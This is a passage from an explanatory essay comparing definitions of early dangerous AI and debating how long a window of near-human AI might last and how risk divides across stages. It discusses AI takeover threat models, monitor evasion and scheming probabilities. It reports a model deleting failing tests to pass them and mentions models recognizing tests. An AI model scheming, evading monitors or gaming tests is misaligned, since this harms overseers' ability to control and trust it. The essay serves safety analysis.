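*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes 14 measures that would fill some of these gaps. Companies could easily collect several of them, such as how many researchers they employ and how they divide their computing power. Another measure is the capital share of research spending, which would rise if a company shifted spending from people to chips and AI. Companies could also record how researchers spend their time, though this takes more effort. No single measure is reliable by itself. For example, a company might hire more researchers because AI has made each of them more valuable, so a growing staff would not show that automation had stalled.

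Some of the measures concern danger more than usefulness. A company could list its AI systems' permissions, count the high-stakes decisions they make, and record any attempts they make to subvert the research. Chan and colleagues would be especially worried if a company gave AI more of these decisions while finding more defects in the AI's work. They suggest that governments set up ways for companies to report sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. That would at least let somebody outside the companies see the evidence that METR could not publish.

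More data might not bring experts into agreement. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on automated AI R&D for people from AI companies, government, universities and other organizations. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that would level off much earlier. They often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how research works.

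Some pictured AI as a multiplier on the whole research process. It would add perhaps 20 per cent to output at first, then make research 10 and later 100 times as productive as it took over more of the work. This growth could still fade if improvements became too hard to find. Others thought the slowest task would limit the speed of research, so automating code would only leave researchers waiting for other tasks to finish. Research may also keep producing new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, in which case progress might be very fast with people still central to it.

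Anthropic's doubling is consistent with all of these views. Someone who expects an explosion can treat it as the first stage and point out that METR found no obvious bottleneck ahead. Someone who expects a plateau can answer that AI has automated the work that is easiest to specify and check, and that the lack of new ideas in TasteVal is what we would expect to see if a bottleneck were coming. Toner and colleagues note that when no bottleneck has appeared, it's hard to know whether none exists or research hasn't reached it yet.

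### AI that is far beyond people in mathematics

The harder question in late 2026 may be whether the best systems are still below the upper limit. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each in 2000. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. A computer checked the proof. An OpenAI model had already disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős in May, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

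No human mathematician has a record like this, but part of the advantage comes from the amount of work done. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 hours, as much as one person working full time for 440 years. Speed and numbers do not count towards being wildly superhuman. But they can't explain the whole advantage, since many excellent mathematicians had spent decades on the same problem.

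The origin of the idea is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the proof is still a remarkable feat, but it is weaker evidence that AI can find the decisive idea by itself.

Even if AI is far better than people at solving mathematical problems, it would not be wildly superhuman by the definition, which requires it to be far better at nearly all mental work. Solving problems is only part of the job even within mathematics. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI could now solve major problems but argued that the real goal was understanding. The best systems also still have ordinary weaknesses elsewhere, such as failing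 to repeat an experiment to see whether the result was luck.

Mathematics is less self-contained than chess, however, because physicists, engineers, algorithm designers and cryptographers all use it. An AI that can solve almost any well-defined mathematical problem is therefore likely to be exceptional in several other fields too. The definition does not specify how many fields an AI may dominate before it counts as far better than people at "nearly all" of them.

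### Judging uneven systems

The definition is easiest to apply to an AI that is about equally good at everything. In this invented example, two systems have the same average score, and a score of 100 is the level of the best human expert in each ability.

| Ability | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Solving mathematical problems | 300 | 120 |
| Coding | 150 | 120 |
| Choosing research problems | 60 | 120 |
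| Carrying out a long plan | 50 | 120 |
| Evading monitors | 40 | 120 |
| Average | 120 | 120 |

System A would be very useful to mathematicians, but it would probably fail at a takeover, which requires long-term planning and evading monitors. System B beats the best experts at everything in the table, though never spectacularly. It is much closer to TEDAI and probably much more dangerous. Swapping System A's scores for mathematics and evading monitors would leave its average unchanged, but no company should then trust its monitors to catch the system.

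The three conditions therefore depend on different abilities. Usefulness may come from one or two great strengths, as it does in System A. Danger usually depends on several abilities at once, because to take over, an AI must do every necessary step itself or get people or other AIs to do it. Whether an AI is wildly superhuman depends on how few weaknesses it has left.

It is unclear whether an AI that is strong at AI research would also be strong in other fields. Some participants at the Georgetown workshop thought it obvious that an AI able to automate AI R&D would also succeed at many other things. Others expected it to need large amounts of new data for each field, or long periods of trial and error. An AI can run thousands of software experiments in a day, but it can't learn to run a factory that way. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how much data AI systems need to learn an unfamiliar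 task, and whether that amount falls as research becomes more automated. If the amount doesn't fall, the first AI to automate AI research could be as uneven in its abilities as System A.

Unevenness also weakens one reason for an upper limit, which is that a company can test its safeguards with human experts in the AI's place. If the safeguards depend on encryption and the AI is far better than any human codebreaker, that part of the test is worthless, even if the AI is mediocre at everything else. The company could still use people to test whether its staff would fall for the AI's lies, but it would need some other way to protect its keys.

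## How the choice of definition changes an estimate of risk

The definitions measure different things from different starting points. The table sets the main ones side by side.

| Definition | Quantity measured | Baseline | Cost limit | Ability or actual use | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover without safeguards but not with them | Chance of a takeover | A world with no special safeguards | None | Ability | Able to take over despite safeguards |
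| Greenblatt's thirtyfold speed-up | Time to finish a fixed research task | Research at the time of GPT-4 | Less than double the marginal cost | Ability | None |
| 10x AI | How much faster the staff would have to work | Public AI of January 2023 | No more than the company pays in salaries | Ability, after time to adopt it | None |
| TEDAI | Quality and speed of remote work | Top experts with the AI of January 2023 | Five times the expert's cost | Ability | None |
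| Karnofsky's test of jobs and wages | Share of the world's jobs or wages | 2016 | Roughly the cost of employing people | Ability | None |
| Bowman's drop-in worker | Remote jobs AI could take over | None stated | None stated | Ability | None |
| End of Alexander's diffusion gap | Share of knowledge work AI does | None stated | None | Actual use | None |
| Anthropic's doubling test | Speed of AI progress | Fastest sustained rate without much help from AI | None | Actual use | None |
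| OpenAI's High | Help given to each researcher | 2024 | None | Ability | The Critical level |
| OpenAI's Critical | Research skill, or time to produce a model generation | 2024 | None | Either | None |
| Clymer and colleagues' sabotage threshold | Research productivity lost without AI agents | Loss of half the technical staff | None | Actual use | None |

Only the takeover definition excludes superintelligence. OpenAI's High level has another level, Critical, above it, but a model can reach Critical without being wildly superhuman. An estimate based on any other definition has to count only the first systems to qualify, or it will include most of the risk from superintelligence.

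### A 10x AI that never leaves the company

Suppose a company trains a 10x AI and uses it only for its own research. AI progress at the company becomes 3.2 times as fast, which is Greenblatt's estimate for such a system. The AI could do remote jobs that earn 30 per cent of the world's wages and make up 20 per cent of its jobs, but it is poor at work that depends on vision. With no safeguards, it would have a 60 per cent chance of taking over the world. With the company's safeguards, it has a 0.5 per cent chance. (Apart from the 3.2, these figures are invented.)

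| Definition | Does the system meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover without safeguards but not with them | Yes | 60 per cent without safeguards, 0.5 per cent with them |
| Thirtyfold speed-up | Unclear | Depends on what the cost limit covers |
| 10x AI | Yes | True by construction |
| TEDAI | No | Top experts are better at some remote work |
| Karnofsky's test | No | Below half on both jobs and wages |
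| Drop-in worker | No | It can't do every remote job |
| Half of knowledge work | No | Nobody outside the company uses it |
| Anthropic's doubling test | Yes | Progress is 3.2 times as fast |
| OpenAI's High | Yes | It helps far more than one assistant per researcher |
| OpenAI's Critical | No | Progress is less than five times as fast, and its research skill is not superhuman |
| Sabotage threshold | Yes | The company would lose most of its research productivity |

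The system meets five of the eleven definitions and fails five. Whether it meets the thirtyfold definition is unclear, because a 10x AI gets its rating while costing no more than the staff's salaries. If spending is limited each month, there is little extra money to spend, so the system would almost certainly fail. If spending is limited over the whole project, the team in the earlier example could spend 89 times its usual monthly salaries on AI labour. This extra labour might raise a tenfold speed-up to thirtyfold, or the extra copies might mostly wait for each other's results.

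Small changes in assumptions could change some of the other answers too. Under the square-root rule, the system would fall just short of Anthropic's doubling. Whether it meets the takeover definition depends entirely on the figures of 60 and 0.5 per cent, which do not follow from its being a 10x AI.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the company's safeguards lapse. The chance of a takeover is then 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 6.5 per cent. An analyst using the takeover definition would count all of this as risk from early dangerous AI, while one using TEDAI or the share of knowledge work would count none of it, because by those definitions early dangerous AI has not arrived yet.

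### What a few years of near-human AI would change

The risk from this class of AI also depends on how soon developers build superintelligence. If they went from a 10x AI to superintelligence in a few weeks, near-human AI would have little time to cause a catastrophe or help anyone prevent one.

Researchers argued about this at length in response to *The Problem*, an introduction to the risk of extinction from AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, posted it to a forum in August 2025. MIRI's research leadership put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

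MIRI expects AI to pass through the human range quickly, so it thinks AI is unlikely to stay for long at about the level of the best human scientists. In the game of Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can enlarge an AI far more easily than evolution can enlarge a brain.

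In the discussion of *The Problem*, Greenblatt objected to its claim that AI vastly surpasses people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. The counterexamples included chess, essays, programming and recognizing dogs in photographs. A defender of the document admitted that the wording was exaggerated, and roughly estimated that AI took 40 years to go from playing respectable chess to being far better than any human, 8 years at Go, and 5 at recognizing dogs.

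The defender added that these gaps shrink if a task has a minimum standard. Suppose somebody needs a program that mislabels fewer than one photograph in ten. A program that falls just short of that standard is useless for the job, but a slight improvement would let it do the job faster and more cheaply than any person. This is a fair point about how suddenly employers might switch to AI, but it doesn't show that the class will be short-lived, because a cheap, fast program that labels photographs about as well as a person is not wildly superhuman.

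Greenblatt's list also included mathematics, where AI has since solved problems that people had failed to solve for generations. These solutions still came years after language models began doing simpler mathematics.

*Foom and Doom 1* gives another reason to expect a short window. It argues that for a possible future kind of AI that, unlike language models, would not learn by imitating people, making the AI "relevant at all" would be only slightly easier than making it superintelligent. One reader replied that developers could mix imitation into almost any kind of AI, which would make the transition more gradual. The reader also pointed out that language models took many years of research, even though a 30-page guide could explain their core. The paper's argument is therefore a reason to be less confident about the length of the window, but it has little bearing on a takeoff that starts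 from today's systems.

Shlegeris thought that several years of near-human AI would greatly change the argument for catastrophe. Before superintelligence arrived, everybody could see that AI was a huge development. Researchers could study real systems to find out when serious misalignment appears and which remedies work. The AIs could do alignment research, and people could use them for jobs that would be too dangerous to give a superintelligence. Near-human AIs might be misaligned too, but Shlegeris thought people could probably control them. The blog post *Comments on MIRI’s The Problem* (2025) adds that near-human AI could judge the risk itself and warn its developers, though they would first need a reason to believe it.

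One of the two Redwood researchers estimated that a three-year window would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. Shlegeris put the overall chance of takeover at about 35 per cent. Dividing MIRI's 90 per cent by three gives 30 per cent, which suggests that much of the gap between the two camps could come from their assumptions about this window. The comparison is rough because MIRI's figure is for extinction and assumes a weak response from governments.

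A MIRI contributor who had worked on the document answered that nobody could be very confident about the period between current AI and superintelligence. The contributor thought people who planned to make the most of that period were too sure of what it would be like. Their hopes included AI that improves human judgement, a breakthrough in understanding what happens inside models, and a last-minute pause. Each had some chance of working, but the contributor expected them to fail together.

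If five plans are independent and each has a 10 per cent chance of success, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one works. If all five rely on the same assumption, such as having two years to carry them out, the chance could be close to 10 per cent. The contributor preferred a moratorium because it would help in more possible futures, and thought it was the sort of policy to choose when nobody knows what will happen.

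Shlegeris objected partly to the document leaving the window out. He thought an honest account should mention two years of near-human AI even if they would not save anyone, since many readers' disagreement with MIRI depends on those years. He compared the omission to warning that enemies will invade America's east coast without knowing which coast they will choose. The contributor replied that it was unclear whether an attack on the other coast would be better, and thought most of the document's arguments also held for a slow takeoff.

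Greenblatt said there would be a window if takeoff were slow enough to leave more than about six months to a year in which AI was very helpful for safety research. This would not require a pause or a technical barrier. It assumes much less than a three-year window does, but it leaves much less time to fix mistakes.

### The first attempt that counts

MIRI mainly replied that a longer window would not remove the central difficulty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, compared AI to a young dragon in a city. Its keepers can make mistakes while it is small and learn from them. Once it can burn the city down, whatever they learned has to work the first time, whether the dragon took a day or ten years to grow up. A hundred dragons with a hundred owners would not help, because the dragons as a group would still eventually become too strong.

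Shlegeris agreed that nobody could remove all the risk from this step, but said the argument did not show that the risk was high. People often rely on machines in untested conditions. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The risk depends on whether the new conditions differ in a way that would make the machine fail.

He then separated two levels of ability that the dragon story combines, the level at which AI begins to plot against people and the level at which it could win. If plotting starts well before AI could win, researchers can watch it happen in weak systems and test remedies. If it starts only well after AI has become better than people at everything, developers will for a time have very capable systems that are not plotting and can help them prepare. The danger is greatest if AI reaches both levels at the same time. Shlegeris saw no strong reason to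 expect that, since some people plot against others without being anywhere near able to overpower humanity. He claimed only that MIRI had not answered his arguments, not that they were very robust.

Another commenter thought the first attempt was still unusually hard because an AI might know whether its chance to take over was real. The commenter compared this to a satellite with separate software for "test mode" and "launch mode", and engineers who could run the launch software only in space. Shlegeris replied that researchers could offer weaker AIs realistic but fake chances to take over and use these to improve their methods. Making the fake chances convincing has probably become harder since then. GPT-6.2 Astra recognized tests more often than its predecessor, so good behaviour in a staged takeover is weaker evidence than it would have been in 2025.

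Yudkowsky used an example to explain why he expected the step to fail. In it, 24 things change between the stage when mistakes are survivable and the stage when they are not. Researchers notice earlier versions of half of them, and they anticipate and test for another six. Nobody foresees the remaining six. He concluded that if those six break a third of the researchers' solutions, everybody dies.

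*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* discusses this reasoning in an invented dialogue, in which one speaker points out that almost anything looks unlikely if you divide it into enough steps. If each of 24 independent steps has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that all of them succeed is only 29 per cent (0.95²⁴). For an overall chance of 90 per cent, each step would need a chance of about 99.6 per cent, which most people would hesitate to give. But steps are often not independent. A sceptic could have listed hands, birds, colours and composition as separate obstacles to AI that draws pictures, but one training method dealt with all of them.

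The conclusion also depends on whether every safeguard has to work. If a developer has three safeguards, each with a two-in-three chance of surviving the unforeseen changes, the chance that all three survive is 30 per cent, but the chance that at least one does is 96 per cent. A commenter made this point about monitors, any one of which could be enough to get an AI shut down. But 96 per cent is too optimistic for a capable AI, which would look for one weakness that defeats all the monitors at once.

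The number 24 was only an illustration, so the relevant evidence is how often new problems surprise developers. Yudkowsky cited a version of Anthropic's Claude that deleted failing software tests instead of fixing the code. Shlegeris answered that many people, including Yudkowsky, had predicted this kind of cheating years earlier, and that developers had since reduced it even as models became more capable. He thought that if researchers kept improving their methods until AI could nearly replace them, the methods would probably still work for systems trained with about ten times more effective computing power. He added that real companies would probably be much more reckless than that.

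A reader of the dialogue suggested interpreting such a record by whether the team prevents problems or fixes them only after they appear. A team that repeatedly prevents problems has earned some confidence, but if it fixes each one only afterward, we have reason to doubt that it will prevent the next. By this standard, the cheating is mildly bad news even though people had predicted it, because developers still had to fix it after it appeared.

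Shlegeris said he would worry more if strange behaviour turned up with every tenfold increase in effective computing power, and researchers could not find it in weaker models even when they went back and looked. His examples of such behaviour were emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general, and subliminal learning, in which one model passes on a trait to another through apparently unrelated data. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test, because a problem that researchers could have found in a weaker model can still kill people if nobody looked for it in time.

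### Help from AI that could win

Much of the window's value depends on AI doing safety research. Rogero criticized this idea in a series of posts in October 2025, using Greenblatt's own thought experiment about AI systems that outperform top human experts at AI R&D, safety research and philosophy.

Greenblatt supposed that such systems exist, that they try hard to do what the company wants, and that the company lets them run its research. Together they would do 3 million years of work per year, the output of 60,000 copies working at 50 times human speed. If a fifth of the copies worked on alignment, each of those 12,000 would do about 8 years of work in two months and 25 years in six. Greenblatt thought this would probably be enough, unless takeoff was very fast or alignment was very hard.

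Rogero's first objection was that systems this capable could take over the world. He thought it about 70 per cent likely that any AI with enough thinking power to solve alignment could also defeat humanity. An AI that spent years of its own time studying the motives of AI systems would also notice that its own motives differed from those of its developers. He thought it made little difference whether such an AI was 10 or 15 per cent aligned, since it would still get more of what it wanted by taking over. He accepted that a system might in principle be clever enough to solve alignment but too weak to rebel. However, he expected companies racing to build more capable models to pass straight through that level.

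Greenblatt agreed that AI able to take over all safety research could also take over the world if misaligned. Handing over the research would almost by definition give it the chance to do so. At that point, Greenblatt was relying on the systems being aligned well enough to trust, rather than on safeguards.

Rogero and Greenblatt were therefore partly discussing different classes of AI. The takeover definition covers AI only up to the level where it could take over despite safeguards. Rogero argued that no AI below that level can solve alignment. Greenblatt accepts that such AI can't do all the work, but expects it to do a useful part under close supervision. That work would help align a somewhat stronger system, which would do the rest.

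Greenblatt also thought Rogero had set the wrong task. In Greenblatt's view, developers would only have to align systems just capable enough to take over safety research, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. Those systems would have to reliably pursue their developers' aims, including on open-ended questions where people could not easily check the answers. Rogero understood alignment to mean that an AI would steer the future much as humanity would after careful reflection, which makes a near-human AI about as hard to align as a superintelligence. Under Greenblatt's definition, aligning a near-human AI could be much easier, though it would still have to remain trustworthy as it came to understand its own motives and options.

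The two also differed about whether such AIs would normally be misaligned. Rogero assumed they would be, arguing that people who knew how to build a powerful AI without misaligned goals would not need its help to solve alignment. Greenblatt put the chance that systems at this level would scheme at around 40 per cent if no special effort was made to prevent it. Greenblatt put the chance that they would not scheme and that people would also have enough time to hand over the research successfully at perhaps 35 per cent. Those figures imply that, even if the AIs are not scheming, the chance of a successful handover is only about 58 per cent (0.35 ÷ 0.6).

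The risk also depends on how companies divide their resources. Rogero argued that if alignment is at least as hard as making AI more capable, a company that spends 95 per cent of its resources on capability will end up with a very capable and misaligned AI. Greenblatt had used that split in a separate example. Greenblatt also guessed, very crudely, that developers would succeed if they got the equivalent of 20 years of work from 100,000 AI researchers, or 2 million years of labour, before AI became much more capable. If the 3 million years of labour a year from the first example stayed constant, 5 per cent of it would take over 13 years to do the job, and 20 per cent would take a little over 3 years. Greenblatt expects the supply of AI labour to grow quickly, and the two examples were not meant to be combined. Still, the calculation suggests that a company spending 5 per cent needs either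 the labour supply to grow rapidly without danger growing as fast, or the problem to be easier than Greenblatt supposed.

One commenter compared alignment to digging through sand that might have bedrock beneath it. The sand is work that a vast AI workforce could do in any amount, such as running tests or finding out what individual parts of a network do. The bedrock is problems on which that workforce might make no progress, which for this commenter included deep questions about how agents make decisions. MIRI's supporters often make the related point that some research has to be done in order. The 50-fold speed in Greenblatt's example would help with such research if it were pure thought, because two months would contain about eight years of work. It would help much less if each step had to wait for a training run.

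### What each side would have to show

Shlegeris and Greenblatt's argument depends on the window lasting at least several months and on companies using it. They also have to show that people can get honest safety research from AI when they can't fully check the results, which may be the hardest part.

Shlegeris already accepts that the first decisive attempt is risky, so MIRI needs evidence that methods that work on near-human AI will probably fail on slightly stronger AI, either because AI starts plotting at the same time as it becomes able to win or because many unfamiliar problems appear at once. Rogero has to show that partial alignment is worth almost nothing. His argument is much weaker if a mostly trustworthy AI can reliably help make the next one more trustworthy.

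By late 2026, some evidence existed on how long the window might last. Greenblatt had predicted more than a year between 3x AI and very generally superhuman AI. METR's findings are consistent with Anthropic's models having become 3x AIs around October 2026, but do not establish it. If they did, the prediction will be wrong if very generally superhuman AI arrives before October 2027.

The evidence on whether companies would use the time is mixed. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in 2026 to strengthen its safeguards, so a leading company will sometimes give up speed for safety. But Anthropic has dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors do. A pause of a few weeks is also much shorter than the several years that some of these plans require.

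### When model weights need protection from states

A safe developer gains little from a window if someone steals its model and runs it without safeguards. The choice of definition therefore matters for security, which is expensive and slow to build.

Greenblatt thinks a company needs to be able to resist attacks by the best-resourced states once AI makes the people who improve its software more than five times as productive. That level of protection is at least level 5, the highest on the RAND scale that Google also uses. Greenblatt would want even stronger protection soon after AI passes a tenfold speed-up in AI research, weapons or hacking.

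Bowman's plan set the requirement later. For the first systems that could replace people in every remote job, he proposed a defence against all but the most sophisticated attacks by states. Greenblatt read this as roughly level 4, which would stop a state's routine operations but not its highest-priority ones. The plan seemed to reserve stronger security for "broadly superhuman" AI. Yet Bowman expected the weights of the first systems that could do every remote job to become one of the most sought-after resources in history, and Greenblatt argued that they would therefore need the strongest protection straight away.

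The burden of meeting these standards seems to explain part of the disagreement. Bowman described his earlier standard as about the most that Anthropic could do without seriously interfering with its research and products. Greenblatt agreed that reaching level 5 would be a heavy burden, especially if done in a hurry, but expected national security to matter more than sales by then.

The two marks could be more than a year apart. Kokotajlo estimated that coding uplift, minus one, doubles every five months. If labour acceleration grew in the same way, it would take about 14 months to rise from 5 to 30. Greenblatt guessed 30 or more for TEDAI, which is close to Bowman's drop-in worker. During that time, a company following Bowman's schedule could have a model that Greenblatt considered worth a state's best efforts to steal, with security that would not stop those efforts.

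Anthropic may already have passed the fivefold mark. METR's main estimate of Anthropic's progress corresponds to a labour acceleration of 2.8 to 7.8, depending on the compute bottleneck, and Cotra's estimate is higher. Whether Anthropic should already have the strongest security on the scale therefore depends partly on how easily labour can replace chips, which economists dispute. If Clymer and colleagues are right that most of these security measures take more than two years to prepare, a company has to begin long before it can measure a fivefold speed-up.

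### How risk divides between early and later AI

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* (2025) advises anyone estimating risk at a given level of ability to separate the reasons why risk rises with ability. One is that an AI able to do more reasoning out of sight is more likely to become seriously misaligned. Another is that a more capable AI is better at getting past safeguards. These effects multiply. If the chance of serious misalignment rises from 10 to 40 per cent between two levels of ability, and the chance that a misaligned AI succeeds rises from 5 to 50 per cent, the risk rises from 0.5 to 20 per cent.

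In another invented example, an analyst estimates the chance of a catastrophe at each stage, provided that humanity has got through the earlier ones.

| Stage | Chance of catastrophe during the stage |
|---|---|
| 3x AI | 1% |
| 10x AI | 4% |
| TEDAI | 6% |
| Wildly superhuman AI | 20% |

The chance of getting through all four stages is 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.94 × 0.80, or about 71 per cent, so the total risk is about 29 per cent. If early dangerous AI means only the 10x stage, it accounts for about 4 percentage points of that risk. If it means everything before wildly superhuman AI, it accounts for nearly 11. The broader definition raises early dangerous AI's share of the total risk from about a seventh to more than a third, even though the analyst's beliefs have not changed.

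Responding to Bowman, Greenblatt wrote that a high fraction of the risk seems to come from building wildly superhuman AI, and that earlier risks seem much easier to reduce. He would therefore delay wildly superhuman AI, perhaps for at least five years after AI can replace people in all remote work, and have trustworthy near-human systems use that time to work out what to do next.

Such a delay moves risk from the later stage to the earlier one. Suppose that near-human AI has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in each month that it exists, and that three years of preparation would reduce the later risk from 60 to 20 per cent, a threefold cut. (These figures are invented too.)

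| | One-month window | Three-year window |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from near-human AI | 0.5% | 16.5% |
| Later catastrophe, if humanity gets that far | 60% | 20% |
| Total risk | 60.2% | 33.2% |

The longer window makes the cumulative risk from near-human AI 33 times as high, yet it almost halves the total risk. Somebody who wanted only to minimize the risk from early dangerous AI would therefore choose the shorter window. The reduction in total risk depends on the preparation working. If the later risk fell only from 60 to 55 per cent, the total risk with the three-year window would be about 62 per cent, slightly higher than with the shorter one. Better control of near-human AI would make the delay less risky, since a monthly risk of 0.1 per cent would add up to only about 3.5 per cent over three years.

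The timing of a delay matters as well as its length. In the discussion of *Shut It Down vs Controlled Takeoff*, one participant favoured slowing the whole of takeoff over stopping all development early. Elections, deaths or shifts in power between countries could end a shutdown before AI was good enough to automate alignment research, and companies might then rush through the rest of takeoff as fast as they would have without the shutdown. A five-year shutdown could therefore still leave humanity with the one-month window. The ban might also stop much of the safety research while it lasted.
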